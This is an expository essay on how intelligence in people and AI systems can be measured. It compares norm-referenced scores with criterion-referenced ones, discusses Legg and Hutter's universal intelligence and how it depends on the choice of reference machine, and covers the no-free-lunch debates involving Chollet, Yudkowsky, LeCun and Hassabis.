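# Relative and absolute measures of intelligence: judging capability against the demands of a situation

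## Relative and absolute measures: what a score compares a system with

A measure of intelligence is relative if its value depends on something besides the system under test, such as the tasks in the test, the other test-takers or the opponent in a game. It is absolute if its value would be the same whatever tasks, rivals and circumstances the tester chose. Length is absolute in this sense, because a table's length does not depend on other tables. Intelligence tests have been mostly relative since psychologists began building them in the early twentieth century, and so are most of the scores that AI developers publish. Those scores usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. People use them to conclude, for example, that a system is smarter than most lawyers or twice as capable as last year's. Such conclusions require a quantity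 that belongs to the system itself, which the scores may not provide.

### Performance, ability and demand

Performance is what a system scored on particular tasks under particular conditions. Testers use performance to infer the system's ability, a property that nobody observes directly, and then use ability to predict performance on other tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and adds that more of it should never make success less likely.

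The demand of a task is how much of an ability the task requires. When only one ability is under discussion, this can be called the task's difficulty. A task can demand a lot of one ability and none of another. In a well-known psychological puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to predict where Sally will look for it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, grade demands from 0 to 5 and above, and suggest that this puzzle might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

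A measure of ability is useful because it predicts things that an average score cannot. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can use that average to make an informed estimate of whether the model will solve a given AIME problem, even if they know the problem is one of the very easy ones.

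A system's performance can overstate or understate its ability. It may succeed because it memorised the answer during training. It may also fail at something it is able to do, which is why *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from displaying it successfully. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It will allocate staff poorly when age or gender varies, although it could find the best allocation when neither does.

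*Just aware enough* (2026) takes up a suggestion by the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo that testers should judge specialised systems by their tasks and general ones by their abilities. A company that buys a spam filter needs to know how much spam it catches, but not how intelligent it is. Task results tell a buyer less about a general system, because people will also use it for things no tester has tried.

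### Tasks, opponents and conditions

Scores are most commonly relative to the tasks in the test. Zhou and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, on about 3,800 questions that chiefly demand knowledge of natural science, and it answered 62% of them correctly. They then considered padding the set with hundreds of copies of its 699 hardest questions, which would lower the average to below 40% without changing how much science the model knows. In their view, performance depends on both the system and the mix of tasks, so changing either one changes the score.

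A score can also be relative to opponents. A chess player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. The rating measures nothing else, and a player who had never met a rated opponent could not have one. For chess this is mostly harmless, because being good at chess and beating people at chess are nearly the same thing. In other fields, how good a system is and how often it wins can differ more. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines one model that outscores another in 99.9% of coding contests. Those odds of about a thousand to one don't show that the winner is a thousand times better at coding, since it might be only slightly better but very consistent.

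A score also depends on the test conditions, including how much time the system had, which tools it could use, and how much money the tester spent on computing power. A pupil with a calculator is not taking the same arithmetic test as a pupil without one, even if the papers are identical. With AI, the conditions are unusually easy to change. An operator can often make the same model answer twice as fast by giving it more hardware, and most people would not call the faster copy smarter. But speed still matters. The *y-axis* essay observes that an answer from OpenAI's old GPT-4 within a second is generally worth far more than one from the newer GPT-5 that takes a year. A score is therefore incomplete without its time limit and budget, and scores obtained under different budgets may not be comparable.

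### Comparison groups: the case of IQ

Finally, a score can be relative to a comparison group. The group changes only how people interpret a performance, whereas an opponent changes the performance itself, because a chess player has to respond to the other player's moves.

Psychologists call a score norm-referenced when it states a position within a comparison group. IQ is the standard example. The test's publisher first gives the test to a large sample of people of about the same age as the test-taker, then compares the test-taker's raw score with theirs to get a rank, such as better than 84% of the sample. The publisher then converts the rank into the matching point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score better than 84% of the sample becomes an IQ of about 115, and one better than 98% becomes about 130. The average, the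 standard deviation and the bell shape are all conventions, and the conversion produces the bell shape however the raw scores were distributed.

A person's IQ can change even if the person doesn't, because the score depends on the group they are compared with. In many countries, raw scores on intelligence tests rose by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade over much of the last century. At that rate, someone who would score 100 against a sample from thirty years ago would score about 91 against a sample from today. The comparison group changes much faster for AI systems. Zhou and colleagues note that statistical methods which derive abilities from a whole population of models give different results whenever new models are added, and that the factors researchers extracted this way changed within months. "Human level" is also a norm-referenced phrase. In *From Human-Level AI Tales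 to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that claims of human-level performance depend on which humans the researchers sampled and on the mix of tasks.

The alternative is a criterion-referenced score, which shows which tasks a test-taker can do, regardless of how many others can do them. The education scholar James Popham traces the idea to the psychologist Robert Glaser in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each one with earlier trainees, which suited an air force with many applicants and few places. In the late 1950s he turned to programmed instruction, whose designers revised their teaching materials until nearly every student learned the content. Nearly all of them then scored near the top, so ranking them became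 meaningless. (AI benchmarks have the same problem, called saturation, when the best systems all score close to 100%.) In 1963 Glaser proposed comparing each student's score with the content instead of with other students' scores.

Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. If a pupil spells 90% of the sample correctly, we can infer that the pupil has mastered about 90% of the list. The same result might put that pupil at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on the classmates. Both readings come from one test, so strictly speaking "norm-referenced" describes an interpretation of a score rather than a test. Neither reading is better for every purpose. A school that wants the best pupils for five places in a special mathematics class needs a ranking because, as Popham remarks in *Popham on the Types of Test*, "best" is a relative word.

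Popham calls criterion-referenced interpretation absolute. It is absolute in that it does not compare a person with other people, but the score still depends on the choice of tasks. "Has mastered 90%" means 90% of those 250 words, and a harder list would give a lower figure. If the description of the tasks is vague ("can read complex texts"), the claim is vague too.

### What the numbers can bear: three kinds of scale

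A tester who has settled what a score is relative to still has to work out what arithmetic the score supports. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the arithmetic they support, and temperature illustrates the three kinds that matter here.

Someone without a thermometer can dip a hand in five bowls of water and number them from coldest to hottest, which gives an ordinal scale. Bowl 4 is hotter than bowl 3, but the difference may be tiny or enormous. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 20 to 30 degrees equals the step from 30 to 40, and the steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 68, 86 and 104. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an object at 60 °C is not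 twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, which have a different ratio. The Kelvin scale starts from a true zero, which makes it a ratio scale. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the hotter one is hotter by about a tenth.

A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for the number of right answers, so a pupil who scores six out of ten has 50% more right answers than one who scores four. But the *y-axis* essay argues that it would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics. The pupil with the higher score is probably better, but the size of the gap in scores may not match the size of the gap in ability. This limits what a graph of AI scores over time can show, because the claim that progress is speeding up depends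 on the sizes of the gaps.

IQ has the same weakness. Fitting scores to a bell curve treats the step from 85 to 100 as the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145, but no one has measured whether it is. Stevens listed intelligence among the attributes that psychologists assess on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales". He wrote that averages of ordinal scores are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but that they often lead to useful results.

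Temperature once seemed as unsuited to measurement as intelligence may seem now. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out in 1896 that the fluids in thermometers expand at different rates, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. He held that "equal intervals of temperature" had no definite meaning until people chose a standard fluid. Romero and colleagues argue that the metre and the degree also began as conventions, and they see no objection in principle to doing the same for cognitive abilities. That seems right for units and reference points, but convention alone doesn't make the sizes of gaps on a scale informative. Thermodynamics eventually provided a physical theory that did this for temperature, and there is no such theory yet for intelligence.

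### How two fair tests can disagree

A plot of a system's success rate against task difficulty typically stays near 100% across the easy tasks, drops through a middle band and flattens out near zero. The curve's usual mathematical form comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B on natural science. Adding copies of hard questions to the test would lower the average score but leave the success rate at each level, and therefore the measured ability, unchanged.

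That result is attractive, but it does not resolve every disagreement between tests. An invented example has two systems and three bands of difficulty, and each test draws equally on two of the bands.

| | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | Easy-and-medium test | Medium-and-hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 90% | 20% | 92.5% | 55% |
| System B | 97% | 70% | 45% | 83.5% | 57.5% |

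A wins the easier test by nine points and B wins the harder one by two and a half, though the systems haven't changed and neither test contains a mistake. A is reliable up to a certain difficulty, after which its scores drop sharply, while B is less reliable on medium tasks but better on hard ones. Because their performance curves cross, whoever chooses the mix of tasks also decides the winner. On a test made only of medium and hard tasks, A wins if more than five-ninths of the tasks are medium. If A had been ahead at every level of difficulty, it would have won on any mix.

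When ability is read off the curve, the ranking of the two systems depends on the success rate required. With straight lines drawn between the bands, B still succeeds half the time at a difficulty where A no longer does, so B has the greater ability by the 50% rule. If the requirement is success four times in five, A can meet it on harder tasks than B can. Each system's three success rates are stable, but we can say which system is more capable only after specifying how hard the tasks will be or how much reliability the job requires.

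Theorists and testers have responded to this difficulty in four ways. Some hold that intelligence is average success over all possible environments, under a weighting that no particular tester chose, so that one number can express it. Others hold that a system is intelligent only relative to a class of problems, and that a ranking over all problems is uninformative. A psychometric school holds that ability is real and can be measured if testers compare it with the demands of tasks rather than with other test-takers. Still others hold that capability shows in contests, as the ability to beat opponents who are trying to win.

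## The case for one measure over all environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an absolute measure of intelligence. They argued that a norm-referenced score like IQ would suit machines badly, partly because some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others. They also didn't want separate tests for different kinds of subject, like those for children and adults, because a dog, a fly, a robot and a chatbot differ too much in their senses, speed and surroundings for that approach to work. They wanted one number that depends only on the agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts on it.

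Legg and Hutter began by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The hard part was making "a wide range" exact, which they did by including every environment that a computer could simulate.

### The definition, term by term

In this framework the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, but an intelligent player who notices that the coins are biased will change the guess. The tester uses rewards instead of instructions, as in animal experiments, because a tester can't explain the goal to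 a rat.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, including those that involve chance.

V(π, μ) is the total reward an agent can expect in environment μ. Which agent has the higher total can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but the explorer eventually overtakes it. A tester could choose a rate at which later rewards lose value, but each rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so that each environment determines how much early success is worth.

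K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity because it has no pattern for a short program to exploit. The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is 1 bit long counts 512 times as much as one whose shortest program is 10 bits long.

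Some environments have to count more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not give a usable total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would mark 58 as correct. Legg and Hutter's weighting ensures that agents who reason this way do better on average.

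*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explicitly rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One can agree that an agent should prefer simple explanations and still doubt that success in a simple world is worth more than success in a complicated one. Complexity is also distinct from difficulty, since even an enormously complex environment is very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

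The definition gives sensible results for some simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher, and one that also remembers its previous move scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate K in general, so no computer could run AIXI and nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition rather than a test.

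### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs it. A task that needs one instruction on one machine may need a page of them on another. So the weights in the formula depend on the choice of machine, and that choice can decide which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. Agent A earns 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze, and agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. On machine U, the shortest program for the game is 1 bit long and the shortest for the maze is 3 bits, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On machine V, the lengths are reversed.

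| | Game | Maze | Score on machine U | Score on machine V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Agent A is nearly twice as intelligent as agent B on machine U, but B is more than twice as intelligent as A on machine V. Neither agent has changed its behaviour in either environment.

The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs if it first receives a translator of some fixed length, say c bits. Switching machines therefore changes K by at most c bits for any environment. This guarantee is very useful in the theory of prediction, where switching machines adds at most a fixed number of wrong guesses, which hardly matters in a long enough sequence.

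It is much less useful for ranking agents. A change of c bits in K can multiply or divide a weight by 2^c, so an agent's total score can change by the same factor. If A's score falls by the full factor while B's rises by it, A is certain to stay ahead only if it began with more than 2^(2c) times B's score. In the example c is 2, so A would need more than 16 times B's score. With a translator of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in an ordinary text file, the required ratio is about 10^60. The constant also never becomes negligible, because most of the weight belongs to the shortest programs, where a few bits matter most.

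Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

### How far the choice of machine can move a score

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) treat the choice of machine as a choice of weights, where every computable environment must have a weight above zero. They use a slightly wider class of environments than the 2007 definition and discount later rewards. They prove that the choice of machine can raise or lower a score across almost the whole scale.

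A change of weights can also reduce AIXI's score almost to zero. Suppose a version of AIXI is optimal under one set of weights. For any small margin, such as 0.001, there is another set of weights under which the same agent scores at most 0.001, although the best possible score is at least 0.999. To prove this, suppose the agent's first action is "left". Some environment gives no reward, ever, to an agent that starts with "left" and always gives the maximum reward to any other agent. The new weights assign 99.9% to that environment and divide the rest among all environments in the same proportions as before. These weights are legitimate because every environment still has some weight.

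The upward result is that any policy a computer can follow, however stupid, scores as close to the maximum as we like under some choice of weights. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the chosen policy, and then never gives any reward again. With enough weight on that environment, doing nothing can be almost the most intelligent policy. If only a fixed number of turns counts, there is a machine on which all policies score the same.

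Dropping the weights and calling one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one would not rank any agents. Such a ranking would hold for any mix of tasks, but Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent beats another in this sense. Wherever two policies differ, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. Ranking agents this way therefore requires weights, and the result depends on which weights are chosen.

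These proofs show that bad machines exist. They don't show that two machines that a computer scientist would consider ordinary ever rank two agents differently when anyone cares about the comparison, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural.

### Replies open to a defender

The obvious reply, to admit only natural machines, requires a definition of "natural" that nobody has managed to give. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable ranking of machines based on how easily they simulate one another and proved that no such ranking exists. A defender could instead require a short translator to and from an agreed machine, but somebody would still have to choose that machine.

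The requirement is also weaker than it sounds. Leike and Hutter calculated translator lengths for their rigged machines. One of them makes AIXI stick to a given policy unless the expected reward from doing so is less than a thousandth of the maximum, and that machine needs 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the opposite direction has to include a description of the policy, but that description is short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

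Another option is to ignore the simplest environments, where a few bits make the most difference. Bill Hibbard proposed counting only environments above some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) agree in *Measuring universal intelligence* that this reduces the dependence on the machine, but there is no clear way to choose the minimum, and a test without simple environments can't measure subjects of low intelligence.

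A defender might also accept that the choice of machine is a convention, like the choice of the metre or the degree. But switching from machine U to machine V can change which of two agents scores higher, whereas changing the temperature scale never changes which of two objects is hotter. If everyone agreed on a machine, the score would be absolute in the sense that, unlike an IQ score, it would not depend on other agents, but it would still be relative to the machine.

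### Software and the machine that runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, draws a broader conclusion from Leike and Hutter's results. A program can act in a world only through an interpreter that turns it into behaviour, so its performance depends on both the program and the interpreter. Bennett therefore holds that any claim about the intelligence of the software alone is subjective. He calls the mistake of judging software in isolation "computational dualism", after Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind steers the body through the pineal gland.

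The argument is sound for one role that the reference machine plays in Leike and Hutter's paper, but it conflates that role with another. AIXI itself uses a reference machine to judge which explanations are simple, so an AIXI built on a different machine behaves differently. That is Bennett's problem, and a tester can deal with it by testing the complete system, interpreter included. The tester also needs a reference machine to weight the environments. Testing the complete system doesn't remove this second dependence, because in the proof about "left" the agent and its behaviour stay the same and only the tester's weights change.

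Bennett offers an alternative that he regards as objective. He treats the agent as part of its environment and equates intelligence with generalising correctly from few examples. The best rule to learn is then the "weakest" one, which fits the examples while ruling out as little as possible. Unlike simplicity, weakness depends on what a rule permits rather than how it is written down. From this he derives an upper bound on intelligent behaviour, and he concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed.

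The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption on the ground that nothing in the environment favors one goal over another. Equal likelihood is still a choice of weights, even if it looks neutral. Whether a rule counts as weak also depends on the vocabulary available for stating rules, which is always finite in a physical system. An upper bound on what any system could do with a task doesn't provide an overall score for ranking two existing systems.

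### From the definition to a test

Work on a practical test began before the 2007 definition. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published the C-test, which uses letter series graded by a computable relative of K that also accounts for running time. The series a, d, g, j (answer: m) has complexity 9, and harder items reach 14 or more. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) reports that people's C-test results correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 other researchers showed that fairly simple specialised programs could score reasonably well on some IQ tests, which made it hard to maintain that such series measure general intelligence in a machine.

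The environments in Legg and Hutter's definition respond to what the agent does, so the agent has to plan and explore as well as spot patterns. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found that a tester could not simply sample environments using the definition's weights. About 16 environments with programs of 4 bits or fewer would carry about 95% of the weight, and many simple environments are useless for testing, such as one that always gives the same reward. They also doubted the resulting ranking. An agent that solves every environment up to 20 bits and none beyond would score very well, but it isn't clear that it is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at every level of complexity.

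Their alternative is an "anytime" test, which the tester can stop at any moment to get an estimate that improves the longer the test runs. It excludes environments in which the agent's actions can cease to matter. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that random behaviour earns 0 on average. The difficulty adapts to the subject, which gives complex environments more influence than they have in the original formula. The test also takes speed into account, so it can handle very slow and very fast subjects.

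Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version, without adaptive difficulty or timing, on 20 people from a university department and on Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard program that learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings. Each subject explored seven small worlds of three to nine connected cells. Two figures called Good and Evil moved around in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively. The subjects had to work out which was which and stay close to Good. The test took 350 moves, or roughly 20 minutes for a person.

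The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as university staff. The conditions also favoured the program, because the researchers had tuned its settings by trying 400 combinations on worlds of this kind, while the people could not carry over what they learned in one world to the next. But they suspected that the main fault was in the weights, because a preference for short programs leaves almost no room for rich interaction, other agents that react, or knowledge that builds up over time.

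The approach worked better with a single kind of subject. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) gave Q-learning 10,000 moves per world and compared it with three simple programs. In one eight-cell world, a program that moved at random scored about 0, one that followed Good whenever it was in an adjacent cell scored just under 0.5, Q-learning reached about 0.625, and a program that could foresee Good's next move scored about 0.83. Across many worlds, Q-learning's score fell as complexity rose, as the theory predicts. The complexity scale therefore tracked difficulty for one learning program, but it failed to put very different agents on one scale, which was Legg and Hutter's reason for wanting an absolute measure.

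How much this counts against the definition is debatable. The trial used few people and a much reduced version of the test. It is also odd to reject a measure because it disagrees with our prior opinion that people are smarter than Q-learning, when the measure was supposed to be more objective than such opinions. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether humans, whose brains specialise in processing human senses, might have less universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. A defender could therefore accept the tie. But then universal intelligence would be some way from what most people mean by intelligence, and Legg and Hutter think the most important property of a definition is that it describes something we can reasonably call intelligence.

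### Predictions instead of rewards

David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by reward at all. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), he points out that people find beer and Netflix highly rewarding, although obtaining them is little evidence of intelligence. In a computer, "reward" is only the name of a variable, and a system might increase that variable without achieving anything. A reward-based measure also mixes intelligence with strength. If two agents both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres but only one is strong enough to do it, the stronger agent gets the higher score.

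Some of these objections apply more to real tests than to the 2007 definition. In that definition, the environment sets the rewards, so an agent can't choose easy goals. Agents differ only in the actions they choose, so none is physically stronger than another. But a tester comparing a robot with a crow would immediately face the problem of the rock.

Gamez proposes to measure how accurately a system predicts its environment, which should be possible for people, animals and machines without considering what they want. In preliminary experiments, his algorithm tracked the changing intelligence of an agent as it explored a maze. However, the measure does not cover planning. Legg and Hutter had already objected to tests without interaction, arguing that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Switching from rewards to predictions also does not settle which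 environments a system should be able to predict, or how much each should count.

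## The case that intelligence exists only relative to a class of problems

Everyone who has proposed a single measure of intelligence has had to decide which environments to include and how much weight to give each. Relativists think this decision is unavoidable because a system can only be intelligent relative to some class of problems, such as those people face. They disagree among themselves about how broad that class can be before calling a system intelligent becomes meaningless.

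### A theorem against general problem-solvers

François Chollet, the engineer who created the widely used deep-learning library Keras, made the relativist case in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He was attacking the prediction that an AI slightly smarter than people would design a smarter one, and so on, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Chollet answered that intelligence depends on the situation, and that humans and octopuses are each specialised in being what they are. He doubted that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body, because it is innately adapted to a body with hands, a mouth and eyes that move with the head. He also thought the no-free-lunch theorem proved mathematically that general intelligence does not exist.

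David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. It is about search, in which an algorithm looks for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. If the sets of inputs and possible values are finite, and every function from inputs to values gets equal weight, then any two algorithms that never repeat an input do equally well on average. An algorithm that moves towards higher values does no better than one that picks inputs at random or one that moves towards lower values.

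The same thing happens in prediction, where it is easier to see. Suppose someone tosses a coin three times, and a rule predicts the third result from the first two. One rule predicts that the third result will match the second, and another predicts that it will differ.

| | HHH | HHT | HTH | HTT | THH | THT | TTH | TTT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same again" | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | 4 of 8 |
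| "Switch" | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | 4 of 8 |

Every possible rule for predicting the third toss, however clever, is right in exactly half of the cases, because whatever the first two results are, one of the eight sequences continues with heads and one with tails.

But suppose that HTH and THT never occur, so that the result changes at most once. "Same again" is then right in four of the six remaining cases, and "switch" in only two. The theorem holds only because every sequence has equal weight. A world like that would be very unlike ours, since tails would still be as likely as heads after a thousand heads in a row. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained about Chollet's essay on his blog. He called the theorem trivial because nothing beats brute-force search on random problems, and he didn't think it revealed anything useful about the limits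 of AI.

### Four ways to predict a coin

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent defender of the prediction that Chollet attacked, gave a longer answer in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted the theorem but argued that some methods are more general than others in any world with regularities. His example compares four ways to predict a coin that may be biased or follow a pattern.

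The simplest method gives heads a 73% chance, whatever has happened so far. Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every degree of bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any tosses, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A human can also notice patterns in the order of the results, which Laplace's rule ignores. The last method is Solomonoff induction, the theoretical method that AIXI uses to weigh explanations, applied here to coin tosses.

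If each method bets on whichever side it thinks likelier, it will be right about this often in the long run. (The last column, which is not in Yudkowsky's example, uses the binary digits of π, with 1 as heads.)

| | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTT repeating | Digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 73% rule | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| Careful human | 73% | 93% | 100% | 50% |
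| Solomonoff induction | 73% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Each method does at least as well as the one above it in every column, but not on every sequence. If Laplace's rule bets on heads whenever the counts are equal, it gets every toss of THTHTH wrong, while the fixed rule gets half right. We would expect this from Leike and Hutter's proof that no agent beats another across all computable environments.

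However, a general method can gain far more than it loses. Yudkowsky concludes that the lunch may not be free but is "not all that expensive". Suppose we judge each rule by the probability it gave to the whole sequence of tosses. Over 1,000 tosses, Laplace's rule gives any sequence at least 1/1,001 of the probability that the fixed rule gives it. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, Laplace's rule will typically give the actual sequence more than 10^170 times as much probability as the fixed rule does. In exchange, it gives slightly too little probability to an enormous number of sequences without any pattern.

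Yudkowsky uses the same coins to answer the octopus example. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed rule, unable to learn to control any other body. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with a head start, as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That rule would also start by giving heads a 73% chance, but after a thousand tosses of the 7% coin its estimate would fall to about 13%. Both would start out specialised, but only the fixed rule would be unable to adapt. Chollet also points to children who grow up in the wild and, by his account, never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that human children reliably grow up around other humans, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could manage without them.

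The two men disagree less than this exchange suggests. Yudkowsky also describes human intelligence as an algorithm for a class of problems, but he thinks the class is very broad. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for learning from experience to work there too. In his version, the weight given to each problem depends on what the world is like rather than on the tester's choice.

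But this doesn't provide a measure of intelligence. His four methods are easy to rank because each can do nearly everything the one before it can. Suppose instead that one program detects repeating patterns and another detects when a coin's bias drifts. To judge which program is more general, we would need to know how common repetition and drift are in the problems we care about, not just that the world has regularities.

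### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, revived the argument on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called the generality of human intelligence "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which he said people are terrible at because their brains don't have the memory to search through moves as a computer does.

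LeCun and three co-authors developed the point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player of all time, but computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They think people mistakenly judge intelligence as a whole by those standards too, defining "general" in terms of human tasks and then declaring humans general.

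The Carlsen example doesn't show that people are specialised. "Good at chess" is a norm-referenced description, like an IQ score, so replacing the humans in the comparison group with computers lowers Carlsen's rank without changing how he plays. How well a system does a task is also different from how many tasks it can learn, so a system could be mediocre at everything and still be extremely general. Tasks that people can hardly learn are better evidence of specialisation, and Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than any human.

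Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as success across all computable environments. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He called a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains qualify because they are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. As for Carlsen, Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

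Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its time, memory and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis's standard is too low in one way, because an old laptop with enough memory can also run any program. Nobody would call the laptop intelligent, since running a program is much easier than finding the right one. The standard is also too high, because no computer program can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited time and memory. For any program that makes predictions, someone can write another that works out each prediction and then does the opposite, which is how the sequence THTHTH defeats Laplace's rule. So Hassabis has to exclude some sequences, and those that remain form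 a class of problems.

The "tiny sliver" is also a questionable measure because it gives every problem equal weight, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. A black-and-white picture of 18 by 18 dots can take more forms than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all the possible rules for sorting such pictures into two groups have no description shorter than a complete list of the answers, so no brain or machine could store one. People can therefore learn only a minute fraction of these rules, but a rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs is more useful than any number of rules without a pattern.

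Judgments of capability also depend on what we count as the system. If it is easy to write a program that beats Carlsen, a person with a laptop is not bad at chess. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about the octopus, suggesting that people could use machine-learning software to work out how to control its arms.

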